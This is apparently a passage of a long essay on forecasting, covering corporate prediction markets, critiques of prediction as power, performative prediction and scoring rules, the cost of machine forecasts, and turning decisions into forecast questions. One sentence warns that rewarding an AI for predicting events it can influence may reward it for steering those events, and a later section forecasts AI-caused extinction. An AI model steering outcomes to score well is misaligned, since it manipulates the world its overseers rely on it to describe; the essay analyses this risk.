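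Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about deadlines. Cowgill and Zitzewitz estimate that contracts on finishing a project on time were overpriced by about 24 percentage points, other things being equal. Members of the project team and their friends were more likely to bet on success, as were new recruits. Optimism also rose briefly after increases in Google's share price. These biases had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied, as traders gained experience and the less successful ones dropped out. Ford's markets on new features also looked too optimistic in the 2013 draft, but the data covered only the markets' first 15 days. The abstract of the 2015 published version mentions optimism only at Google.

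Koch's markets are relevant to Harford's point because their creator wanted them to teach staff to think in probabilities and face their mistakes. He believed this improved the team's other work. The data can't confirm that, because the market prices were well calibrated from the start, which left little room for visible improvement.

### Why companies closed them

Managers did sometimes act on the prices. Google had failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for an important project, and employees had bet heavily that it would not succeed. Another executive told a company-wide meeting about these bets and announced changes to the search. Google filled the post that quarter. Ford said trading had helped persuade it not to offer a built-in vacuum cleaner or a Ford-branded bike carrier.

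Even so, the markets rarely lasted. According to Information Transfer Economics' *Corporate prediction markets aggregate* (2015), Hanson responded to praise for the study by pointing out that the companies in it had discontinued their markets. Yagudin and colleagues found the same pattern elsewhere. Hewlett-Packard's market seems to have ended with the academic collaboration behind it, and Google's ended when its main supporters left.

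Some managers closed markets because of what the prices showed. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies in which senior management shut down or restricted a market after it predicted trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. This fits Hanson's explanation, but there are other possible motives. The managers may already have known about the trouble and wanted to avoid demoralising staff. A price that revealed a serious failure could also have counted as inside information, which would have forced the company to restrict share trading or tell its investors. Google avoided markets on its advertising revenue for this reason.

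Cost probably explains other closures. If 20 employees earning $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, that market costs $1,000 to $40,000 in wages. Yagudin and colleagues put the total for Google's markets at very roughly $1.5 million, with a range of $50,000 to $15 million. The benefits are harder to see, so a company might drop its market after a trial even if its decisions became 20% better. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that prediction markets fail to catch on than they are about any particular reason.

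After its first internal prediction market closed, Google started a second, which drew over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (2021), Schwarz of FutureSearch, then an engineer at Google, and Taylor explained that some important questions, such as how Covid would affect supply chains, have too little past data to train an ordinary statistical model.

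### What cheap machines would change

Optimists reply that institutions have never had a fair chance to use forecasts. Human forecasts can take days and cost tens of thousands of dollars per question. Guild of Scientific Troubadours reports that Anthony Vassalo, co-director of the forecasting initiative at the think tank RAND, says people would need months to make first forecasts on all the topics it follows, before updating any of them. Institutions may have to decide before the forecasts are ready.

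AI forecasters remove most of the practical problems that Story describes. They work without prizes, enthusiastic colleagues or entertaining questions, and a manager can ask a clumsy question and then refine it. They also don't divide staff into winners and losers. A company could give a few people access to forecasts on a secret project that it could never open to a prediction market.

Price alone can't explain the neglect, though. Treasury officials could read forecasting reports for free, and Google put its prediction market's prices on the front page of its internal website. Optimists can reply that free public forecasts seldom addressed the reader's own decision, and that forecasts made to order were expensive. Until recently, hardly anyone could get a forecast on their own question within minutes, so past neglect is only weak evidence of how people will treat such forecasts.

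The market for specialised software offers some support for the optimists. Yagudin and colleagues note that start-ups selling automated predictions of one narrow thing, such as sales, staff turnover or project completion dates, have found customers and attracted high valuations. Each extra prediction costs little and goes to a department that already needs it. Firms are therefore willing to buy forecasts that fit into existing work, though a forecast of next month's sales fits in more easily than one about overall strategy.

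Cheap AI forecasting does less to address the other explanations. AI can suggest questions, but managers still have to recognise which ones matter, and many struggled to think of any in Schwarz's early demonstrations. A board that distrusts average track records has the same reason to distrust an AI's. Internal markets were also meant to bring out what employees knew but were afraid to tell their bosses. AI can read the company's files, but an engineer who expects a project to fail may never have written that down.

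Privacy makes forecasts less threatening but easier to ignore. A manager who consults an AI in private can disregard an unwelcome answer without anyone knowing, whereas at Google the whole company could see the odds on the unfilled post.

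## The case against letting predictions steer public decisions

Many sceptics expect officials to keep ignoring forecasts, but other critics fear that officials will defer to them. The main objections from this second group would hold even if machine forecasts were perfectly accurate. Some get stronger as accuracy improves, because people act more readily on forecasts they trust.

### Predictions as commands

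The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are often bids for power presented as knowledge. Her summary of the book, *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, includes a story about King Louis XI, who ordered his servants to throw his court astrologer out of a window at the king's signal. Louis first asked the astrologer how long he expected to live. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and Louis never gave the signal.

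Véliz builds on the philosopher J. L. Austin's point that some sentences act on the world instead of describing it, as when a registrar marries a couple. She counts predictions among them. As she told Warburton in *The best books on Prophecy*, anyone who says there will soon be no jobs for computer scientists is implicitly telling students to choose another subject. Predictions about society change what people expect and therefore what they do, whereas a forecast of rain has no effect on the rain. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), a podcast interview, she gives the example of a financial agency that causes trouble for a country by predicting it, because the prediction makes investors flee.

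She also treats accurate predictions about people as a warning sign, because the surest way to predict where someone will be tomorrow is to jail them. In her view, a country is a democracy only if nobody knows who will win the next election. This goes too far, since the superforecasters who gave good odds on the 2026 Senate races didn't control any voters. A seat can be predictable because a party has rigged its boundaries or because most people there prefer the same party, and the forecast's accuracy can't show which.

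*Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), a critical review in The Philosopher, disputes Véliz's claim that there are no facts about the future, arguing that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. This dispute matters little for forecasting, because a forecaster who says 60% need only believe that somebody will be able to check the outcome later. Anyone can check a long record of scored forecasts, although Véliz tells McBrien that predictions can't be verified or falsified. Technology executives, whom she criticises most, seldom offer such a record. She accepts that a well-calibrated rain forecast can be a very good educated guess, and she checks a weather app every day.

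Her point about power still applies to forecasters with a good record. *Prophecy* warns that even sincere predictions "can create currents of political influence", and people are more likely to act on a source that is usually right.

Accurate predictions can also make a bad rule look sensible. Véliz says that British legal insurers may fund a case only if they think it has at least a 51% chance of winning, so few people will sue a wrongdoer who can make victory slightly unlikely. She thinks some battles are right to fight even with a 1% chance of success, and notes that many economists once thought it impossible to abolish slavery. Alexander similarly kept supporting an AI treaty despite a machine-generated forecast of 1%. A low forecast can also be self-fulfilling, because the chance falls to zero if every supporter gives up after reading it.

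### From scoring people to forecasting events

Governments and companies already let predictions decide what happens to individuals. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make a decision about them. COMPAS, for example, estimates whether a defendant will offend again or miss a court date. The researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 likely examples and studied eight in detail. They raised seven objections and found at least partial evidence for each in all eight cases.

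Their definition leaves out forecasts of events and policies, and even predictive policing when it directs patrols to areas instead of individuals. Most of the objections still apply to these forecasts in some form:

| Objection | Example from scoring people | Does it apply to events and policies? |
|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student may be likely to drop out only because of a move to another city, so extra help would achieve little | Yes. The chance of a famine doesn't show which aid would prevent it |
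| The measured target differs from the real goal | Courts care about new crimes, but the data record arrests | Yes. Resolution criteria can miss what an official cares about |
| The training data don't match the place of use | Some courts used a risk tool where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its training data | Partly. A machine can research the new case, but its track record may come from easier questions |
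| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS with 137 | Less so. Machines have a good record on short-term events |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk more often | Only when forecasts decide how to divide help or burdens between groups |
| People can't effectively challenge the result | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud | Yes, though the challenge would come from the public or parliament |
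| People adapt to the measure | A proposed kidney-allocation score would have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed younger | Yes. A government could change its behaviour to improve a forecast about it |

Perfect accuracy would remove the objections about training data, the limits of prediction and unequal errors, but institutions would still have to work out what to do, whether they were predicting the right outcome and how people could challenge the decision.

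Wang and colleagues call these systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning that developers should have to justify them before use, whereas critics now have to show that each new system is harmful. They require stronger justification when a public body uses the system, when the consequences are severe, and when the system imposes burdens such as detention. The same tests make sense for event forecasts. A machine's forecast of next month's petrol price needs little justification, but a forecast that triggers an evacuation needs a lot.

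An accurate ranking can leave out considerations that matter to a public decision, as the early US rollout of Covid vaccines shows. A system designed to save the most lives would have ranked everyone by their risk of death. Officials instead used broad categories and put health workers near the front, partly because they deserved it for the dangers they had faced. A better prediction of who would die would not have settled whether that courage should affect priority. The public could also understand and debate the categories, and people could work out roughly when their turn would come.

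Some decisions need only a prediction. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only the chance of rain because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Wang and colleagues found no such case among the systems they studied. Institutions that forecast events probably have more of them, such as a council deciding whether to grit its roads tonight. But someone still has to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Kleinberg's team suggested using predictions to redirect hip and knee replacements away from patients likely to die soon afterwards. By their figures, withholding surgery from the riskiest tenth would avoid 10,512 futile operations and delay 38,533 for people who would have lived, almost four delayed for each one avoided. Patients and doctors may disagree about whether that trade is fair, even when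 a prediction can supply the numbers.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical framework for predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank predicts that a borrower is likely to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this problem defeated economic forecasting, because any authoritative published forecast would change the economy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, recount the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will still be correct after everyone has reacted to it, though that forecast may be harmful.

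Suppose some depositors withdraw their money after reading a respected forecaster's estimate of the chance of a bank run, so that the true chance is 5% plus 0.9 times the published estimate. Publishing 5% makes the true chance 9.5%. Correcting the forecast to 9.5% raises the true chance to 13.55%, and each further correction closes a tenth of the remaining distance to 50%. Only a forecast of 50% would be accurate once published, because 5% + 0.9 × 50% = 50%.

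| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.088 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

A forecaster who keeps adjusting the published probability to match events will therefore drift towards 50%, which makes a run ten times as likely as publishing 0% would. The forecaster's record would still show perfect calibration, because half of the banks given a 50% chance of a run would suffer one. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if it is the best fit to the outcomes that it helps to cause. They prove that repeated retraining leads to a stable model under certain conditions, including that outcomes don't respond too strongly to the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them.

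A forecaster who foresees the effect of publication has a different incentive. If p is the published probability, the expected Brier score is 0.05 + 0.8p(1 − p), which is worst at 50% and equally good at 0% and 100%. The scoring rule therefore gives the forecaster no reason to prefer publishing 0%, which is harmless though it slightly understates the danger, over publishing 100%, which nearly always causes a run.

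Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this conflict is general. Forecasters who maximise their expected score will usually publish a forecast that differs from what they believe will happen once it is published. Retraining and prediction markets instead tend towards self-consistent forecasts, which match what the forecaster expects after publication. For yes-or-no questions, the researchers can design scoring rules that bring the best-scoring answer very close to a self-consistent one if the forecaster's influence is limited. They prove that this is impossible in general when there are more than two outcomes. Their bank-run example has self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, so a rule that rewards honesty could still favour a forecast that ruins the bank.

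An AI developer who rewards a system for accurately predicting events the system can influence may also reward it for steering those events. Training the system on past events would avoid that incentive, because its forecasts cannot change them.

A warning can also turn out wrong because people act on it. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of a cholera outbreak, and its council will chlorinate the water only if the published forecast is above 50%. A forecast of 80% prompts the council to act, which cuts the chance to 10%. The forecaster has probably prevented an outbreak, but the expected Brier score is 0.58, where lower is better. Publishing 50% would have scored 0.25 and left the town in danger. No published forecast can match the resulting risk, because the risk stays at 80% if the forecast is 50% or lower and falls to 10% if it is higher.

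*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses a model to give radiotherapy only to the cancer patients expected to live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model distinguishes those who survive from those who die at least as well as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has changed nothing, and so was useless for the decision. An institution that judges forecasts only by their accuracy could therefore keep a harmful system and scrap one that saves lives.

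### Replies and their limits

Defenders of forecasting can point out that officials already make predictions, though less openly. A judge who refuses bail is guessing that the defendant will flee or offend. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an institution would do without a model, which is usually to apply rough rules or rely on discretion. They report that pre-trial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state introduced algorithmic risk assessments in 2017, but warn that wider reforms make it hard to attribute the drop to such tools.

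A written probability leaves a record that a hunch does not, which is a good reply to the complaint that officials can use numbers to escape responsibility. That reply doesn't answer the worry that a published forecast could start a bank run, which a minister's unspoken hunch can't do. It also fails wherever prediction should not be the main reason for a decision, such as when deciding where health workers go in the vaccine queue.

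Officials could keep dangerous forecasts private. A bank supervisor, for example, could use one to arrange emergency loans before depositors panicked. But a leaked secret warning might cause more alarm than a routine published one, and citizens can't challenge a forecast they never see. Cheap AI forecasting also makes secrecy less effective, because depositors can get their own forecast for a few dollars, and if thousands of them use the same system, its answer is effectively public.

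Conditional forecasts solve part of the cholera problem. The forecaster could publish an 80% chance of an outbreak if the council does nothing and a 10% chance if it chlorinates the water. If the council acts, only the 10% forecast is scored, so the forecaster is no longer marked wrong because the council prevented an outbreak. However, if councils always act on such warnings, nobody can check the 80% forecast that led them to act. For the bank, the supervisor could publish a low probability conditional on a deposit guarantee, which might calm people, but the probability without a guarantee could still frighten them.

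Forecasters can also try to predict the harm a forecast would do. Anyone who knew the formula for the bank could see that publishing 50% was a mistake. This approach works best where people repeatedly react in similar ways. A navigation service, for example, can observe every day how many drivers switch to a road it has called clear. Bank runs are rare, and there is little evidence of how depositors would respond to a warning from a widely trusted machine. Even if forecasters predicted the response correctly, someone would still have to choose whom to protect. Withholding the warning might save the bank, but if the bank failed anyway, depositors would lose money that a warning would have given them time to withdraw.

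## What machine forecasts cost, how many questions they cover and how fast they arrive

The hopes and fears described so far rest on the assumption that institutions can afford a forecast on almost anything, and current prices support it. As of December 2026, a machine forecast costs from less than a cent to about $8, and commercial ones usually arrive within ten minutes. But using thousands of forecasts costs much more than buying them, because people still have to supply private information, check the reasoning and read the answers.

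### The price of one forecast

The lowest prices come from hobbyists. *Deploying a Forecasting Bot*, a superforecaster's account of entering Metaculus's bot tournament, reports that the site's template bot cost $0.109 per question. Cheaper models and simpler reasoning cut that to $0.004, though the author expected to lose some accuracy.

More successful bots cost more to run. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* covered 39 developers who entered the autumn 2025 tournament, 29 of whom had won prizes. The 15 highest-placed winners spent about $1.40 per question, and the other winners spent about $0.50. The developers' working time would be an additional cost.

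In July 2026 Alexander paid FutureSearch $8 for a five-minute forecast about the common cold. By early December, FutureSearch's *Forecast* listed prices of $2 to $5 for a high-effort forecast, which takes five to ten minutes, and $0.25 to $3 for a low-effort one, which takes three to five minutes. Harder questions cost more. There is no discount for quantity, so 200 high-effort forecasts cost $400 to $1,000.

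Running the models accounts for little of this. *OracleProto* (2026), a benchmark that tests models on past events while hiding later information from them, ran 27 model set-ups three times each on 300 questions. At October 2026 prices, the model calls cost $949.50 in total, or about 4 cents per forecast, excluding web searches. The set-ups made only about four calls per forecast. Commercial systems do far more research, and their prices also cover the company's other costs.

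### What human forecasting programmes managed

The best-known human forecasting programme is the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) tournament, which a US intelligence research agency sponsored and the Good Judgment Project won. *Two Directions for Research on Forecasting and Decision* reports that the tournament produced more than a million forecasts on 500 questions over four years.

According to a US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, the five competing research teams recruited thousands of people who spent about an hour a week forecasting, and four of the teams struggled to find and keep enough of them. The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters only a couple of hundred dollars a year in gift cards, although many worked dozens of hours a week. If 2,000 people received $200 each, the gift cards alone would cost $400,000 a year, or $4,000 for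 each of the year's 100 or so questions. An hour a week from each person would add about 1,000 hours of almost unpaid work per question. The sponsor got a new forecast on every open question each day, so a fair comparison is with a machine that also updates daily. At $1.40 per forecast, that would cost $140 per question over 100 days.

RAND's forecasting programme, which has now closed, published 409 questions over seven seasons and collected 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. RAND (2024) reported 124 questions for that year and a selected group of 50 strong forecasters who focused on the topics its clients cared about most. At $1.40 per question, a bot could answer all 409 once for about $573.

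Institutions can also commission a panel of superforecasters. Alexander put the price at tens of thousands of dollars and the wait at weeks, but in *Who are the Superforecasters?* Good Judgment promises answers "within days" of agreeing on the questions with the client, followed by daily updates. Finding superforecasters for a second panel would be slow. According to *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a comparison of ways to combine human forecasts, identifying them means following thousands of forecasters through hundreds of questions over several years. A company can run a second copy of a good bot immediately.

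Governments already pay far more than these sums for analysis that contains no scored forecasts. ExTrac's *Indicative Pricing* (2026), a price list for British public bodies, prices an intelligence report of about 15 pages at £10,000, which would buy at least 2,000 of FutureSearch's high-effort forecasts. Unlike a list of probabilities, the report offers an expert's explanation of a situation, but the comparison shows that machine forecasts would be a very small expense in many public budgets.

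### A budget for 10,000 questions

A finance ministry that followed 10,000 questions, from bond yields to hospital building dates, and updated every forecast weekly would need 520,000 forecasts a year.

| Type of forecast | Price each | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus template bot | $0.109 | $57,000 |
| FutureSearch, low effort | $0.25–$3 | $130,000–$1.56 million |
| Best prize-winning bots, autumn 2025 | $1.40 | $728,000 |
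| FutureSearch, high effort | $2–$5 | $1.04 million–$2.6 million |
| Alexander's forecast, July 2026 | $8 | $4.16 million |

A sensible ministry would pay less by running a cheap bot on all 10,000 questions and buying deeper research only where something had happened, since most of the answers would barely change from one week to the next. Running the template bot on all the questions and $8 forecasts on the 200 most important ones each week would cost about $140,000 a year. The risk is that the cheap bot would fail to flag questions that have become important.

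These sums leave out the work around the forecasts, which starts with writing the questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at FutureSearch that uses AI agents to write them. Starting from 2,500 news articles and company analyses, the system drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents then rejected those that were ambiguous, trivial or hard to judge, and a final step removed duplicates, which left 1,499. At that rate, 10,000 good questions would require about 94,000 drafts. A ministry might accept less polished questions than a benchmark needs, but it would also want questions about its own decisions, which news articles may not suggest.

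Somebody then has to judge the outcomes so that the ministry can learn how accurate its forecasts are. An expert hired by Bosse and colleagues took an average of 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. If the ministry replaced its questions every three months, it would have 40,000 outcomes a year to judge. At 13 minutes each, that would take about 8,700 hours, or the work of five full-time employees, and cost $520,000 at an assumed $60 an hour. Bosse and colleagues' automatic judge avoids most of that expense but made four mistakes on a sample of 100 questions. The ministry could also have people judge a random sample of 1,000 outcomes, which would take about 217 hours. This would estimate the system's overall calibration reasonably well, but not its accuracy on each subject.

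Reading the results would take just as long, about 8,700 hours if staff spent one minute on each of the 520,000 forecasts. In practice, they would look only at large changes, but someone would have to decide what counts as large, and people tend to start ignoring alerts that come too often.

Checking a forecast can cost far more than producing it. An analyst who spent two minutes on each of the 212 sources behind Alexander's $8 forecast would need about seven hours, which at $60 an hour would cost about $424. An institution will therefore have to rely on the system's track record for most forecasts and thoroughly check only the few that major decisions depend on.

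The forecaster also needs facts that are not on the web, and the listed price per forecast doesn't cover the work of supplying and protecting them. FutureSearch describes a company that asked how many subscribers it would have if it kept its price unchanged. With no information about the company, the system gave a range of 660 to 22,000. Adding two sentences on how many subscribers it had and how many joined and cancelled each month narrowed the range to between 1,900 and 2,480. Someone supplied those facts in a few minutes, but a central bank can't send its confidential files to an outside company so easily. It would have to run the system on its own secure computers and control even the web searches, since a search about a particular bank's solvency reveals to the search provider what the central bank is worried about.

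### What more spending buys

More computing power seems to improve forecasts, up to a point. In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models in two versions each, one of which reasoned more before answering. The version that reasoned more scored higher in all eight pairs. The chance of this would be about 1 in 250 if the extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, but they were not fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

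Splitting a question into smaller ones can also improve a forecast. Bosse and colleagues had agents write three to five smaller questions for each of 500 main ones, research and forecast those, and pass the results to the model making the final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The extra work probably multiplied the cost several times, which is worth it for a decision involving millions but not for a routine one.

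Bot makers' budgets provide weaker evidence that spending more improves forecasts. In the autumn 2025 survey, prize-winners made about 28 model calls per question and the others about seven. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers spring 2026, found that a bot's score correlated only weakly with its cost per question (0.17, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and with its number of model calls (0.20). With about 40 bots, either correlation could be due to chance. Even a strong correlation would not show that spending improves forecasts, because the developers who spend most may also be the most skilled.

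FutureSearch found steeply diminishing returns to spending on a different kind of task, research questions that an AI answers by searching the web. The best model scored 53.1% at $0.24 per task and 55% at $0.55.

Extra spending can even do harm. *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* describes one bot that fell from 20th place to about 63rd after its developer added several sophisticated features without testing them. Another developer added an expensive model that used up the day's budget in about four questions. Every later forecast that day was an automatic 50%, and the program gave no warning. This loses a bot some points in a tournament, but a ministry might mistake the 50% figures for real forecasts.

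Pooling bots' forecasts worked best in small teams. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Metaculus Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the weaker bots that join as a team grows.

Shared errors help to explain why the gains from larger teams stop so soon, though they would not make large teams worse. Many bots use the same few models and news sources, so they often make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove a mistake that every bot makes. If all the bots were equally good and the correlation between their errors were 0.5, averaging ten of them would reduce the expected squared error by 45%, and averaging a hundred would reduce it by 49.5%. No team, however large, could reduce it by more than 50%. An institution would therefore gain more from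 adding a second system built on different models and sources than from running its existing one many more times.

### When thousands of forecasts err together

Shared errors matter much more across 10,000 questions than on any one of them. Suppose the ministry adds up its probabilities to estimate how many of 10,000 possible problems will occur. If each forecast is wrong by about ten percentage points in a random direction, the errors largely cancel out, and the total will typically be wrong by about ten problems. If every forecast is ten points too high, the total will be 1,000 too high.

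Bosse and colleagues found an error of this kind. The five combinations of models they tested gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%, but only 29% of the events happened. On 10,000 similar questions, the ministry would prepare for about 4,000 events and see about 2,900. One reason may be that the models gave too much weight to announcements. When a large institution had said it would do something, questions about whether it would happen within three months almost always resolved to No. An institution that scores its forecasts can find and correct a consistent bias like this one.

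FutureSearch deliberately builds another shared error into its system. According to its documentation, its yes-or-no forecasts never go below 3% or above 97%, which keeps it from being almost certain and wrong. This hardly matters for a single question, but for 10,000 possible disasters, each with a true chance of 0.1%, forecasts of 3% would imply an expected 300 disasters instead of ten. Anyone using forecasts to watch for rare dangers should check for such limits first.

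Mistaken assumptions about one-off events, such as the one behind Schwarz's failed forecast of Claude Fable's return, are harder to correct. A ministry might have hundreds of forecasts about fuel prices, airline failures and inflation that all assume a particular strait will stay open to shipping. If the strait closed, they would all be wrong in the same week, when the ministry needed them most. Insurers limit this kind of risk by capping how many houses they cover on one flood plain. The ministry could likewise identify the assumptions that the most forecasts depend on and test its plans against the failure of each one.

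FutureSearch also links its forecasts to one another. After the research is done, a "world model" adjusts each answer to fit what the system has learned from thousands of other answers about the factors they share. The company reports that this improved all nine forecasters it tested, four of them by a statistically significant margin. The adjustment also stops a ministry from planning for high oil prices in one department and low ones in another. But an error in the world model affects every department's forecasts. Customers can switch the world model off if they need independent forecasts.

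Links between questions also make a track record less informative than it looks. If the scores on any two of the 10,000 questions have a correlation of 0.01, the average score across all 10,000 is only as reliable as the average of about 99 unrelated questions. A vendor that advertises a record of 10,000 forecasts may therefore have shown little more than Metaculus did with 99. Agreement between systems can be less informative for the same reason. FutureSearch and Preseen gave similar answers to Alexander's question about colds, but if both relied on similar models and the same articles, the second answer added little evidence.

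### Where speed matters

In Metaculus's spring tournament, the Pros had three days for each question and the bots had 90 minutes. The contest rules set these limits, so they don't show how fast either group can forecast. Commercial systems need only minutes. Human crowds can also be quick once recruited. According to the ACE case study, their forecasts were available within hours, while traditional analysis could take days or weeks.

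Speed matters most in financial markets, where the first trader to spot a wrong price makes the profit. Astral Codex Ten describes a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. He did not expect to repeat this, because his system had already made the easy profits and others with similar systems were competing for the rest.

Governments need speed when a shock makes many old forecasts useless at once. If war broke out overnight, the finance ministry would want all 10,000 forecasts redone by morning. If each took five minutes, a system running about 105 at a time would finish in eight hours. No human forecasting programme has come close to that speed. The new forecasts would still depend on early news reports, which are often wrong, so the ministry might have to run them all again the next day.

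Fast answers also let an official reword a clumsy question and ask again before a meeting ends, which a three-day wait would discourage.

For most large public decisions, it does not matter whether a forecast takes five minutes or three days. A government that takes two years to choose a site for a power station can wait for a panel of superforecasters, and a budget committee that meets every month needs forecasts only once a month.

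### Testing whether cost was the barrier

The price of a made-to-order forecast has fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to less than $10. If high prices kept institutions away, ministries and company boards should now be buying forecasts in large numbers, and should keep buying them after the novelty wears off. Vendors could show this by publishing renewal rates for these customers separately from those for traders. RAND's closure is poor evidence either way, since its closing notice gives no reason.

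An experiment would give a clearer answer. A government could randomly assign a hundred or so teams to one of these conditions for a year:

- The team pays $20,000 for each machine forecast, roughly the price of a human panel, from a budget that it could otherwise spend on something else.
- The team gets the same forecasts free.
- The team gets them free, along with an analyst who helps to turn its decisions into questions.

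Each team would write down its plan before seeing a forecast, so that researchers could count how often teams changed their plans afterwards. If teams with free forecasts changed many more decisions than teams that had to pay, cost was a barrier. If only teams with an analyst changed many more decisions, the main obstacle was knowing what to ask. If hardly any team changed its plans, even with free forecasts and an analyst's help, the sceptics would be right that a lower price does not solve the problem.

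## Turning an institution's decisions into questions that can be forecast

Officials usually start with a worry, such as whether the country is ready for a bad flu winter, rather than a question that a forecaster could answer. Somebody then has to work out which facts about the future would change how officials respond.

### From a worry to a threshold

Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to stockpile an antiviral drug (all the figures here are invented). It could get from the decision to a forecasting question in five steps:

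1. Name the options. The ministry can order the drug by 1 September or go without it. If ministers have already promised to order it, no forecast can help them choose.
2. Find the uncertainties that would change the choice. The supplier has agreed a fixed price, so a forecast of drug prices is useless. The chance of a serious outbreak matters.
3. Pick something measurable to stand for each uncertainty. A serious outbreak could mean more than 30,000 hospital admissions for flu between October and March.
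4. Write the resolution criteria. These name the official statistics to use and cover awkward cases, such as patients who come in with a broken leg and test positive for flu.
5. Set the probability at which the choice flips, before anyone sees the forecast. Officials who set it afterwards can move it to suit the option they already preferred.

For broader issues, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) describes a version with more layers. Analysts split a strategic issue into drivers, and each driver into signals, which are metrics or events that show where the driver is heading. Forecasters answer questions about the signals, and analysts combine the answers into a report or dashboard. Senior officials may not know what to do with the dashboard unless someone has set thresholds for action.

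In the flu example, the stockpile costs £12 million and would avert a £100 million loss if an outbreak came. Buying it is worthwhile if the chance of an outbreak is above 12%, which is the cost divided by the loss averted. The ministry's experts put the chance at 10%, so the ministry does not buy the stockpile, and its expected loss is £10 million.

Now suppose the ministry can get a calibrated forecast before the deadline. The forecast will be 30% one time in five and 5% otherwise, which averages to the same 10%.

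| Forecast | How often | Better choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | One time in five | Buy | £12 million |
| 5% | Four times in five | Don't buy | £5 million |
| Average | | | £6.4 million |

The forecast cuts the expected loss from £10 million to £6.4 million, so it is worth £3.6 million. This is its value of information, which is how much having the forecast before deciding improves the expected outcome. With perfect foresight, the ministry would spend £12 million only in the one winter in ten that had an outbreak, an average of £1.2 million a winter. That is £8.8 million less than the expected loss without a forecast, and no forecast of the outbreak can be worth more than this difference.

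A forecast that only moves between 8% and 11% is worth nothing to this ministry, because it never crosses 12%.

The forecast's value also depends on its accuracy and on how much loss the drug averts. If the forecaster's 30% and 5% were noise and the true risk was always 10%, following them would raise the expected loss to £10.4 million. If the drug averted only £60 million of the loss, the threshold would rise to 20% and the original forecast would be worth £1.2 million. Estimating how much the drug would avert requires a causal forecast, and FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* directs users to a separate tool for that.

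### Asking people what would change their minds

When a worry is larger and more distant, it is hard to find near-term events that bear on it. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a method for finding them, carried out at the Forecasting Research Institute on an extreme subject, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100.

They interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on risks from AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would shift it a lot, usually at successive dates such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. Each event had to be at least 10% likely. The tree links these events by how much each one raises or lowers the chance of the next, and of extinction. A team of question writers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with resolution criteria.

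Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, then about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. They estimated the chance of each question's event and the chance of extinction if that event happened. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction the answer would remove on average, from zero for an irrelevant question to 100% for one that would remove all the uncertainty.

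Let u be the forecaster's current probability of extinction, p the probability of the event, and a and b the probabilities of extinction if the event does or does not happen. The score is [p × D(a, u) + (1 − p) × D(b, u)] ÷ H(u). Here D(x, u) = x ln(x/u) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − u)) measures how far the forecaster's belief moves, and H(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u) measures the forecaster's initial uncertainty.

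One superforecaster put a 0.5% chance on AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of voting, banking or similar parts of life by 2030. That event would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The formula gives the question a score of 25%, because an unlikely event can still be informative if it would raise a forecaster's estimate a hundredfold.

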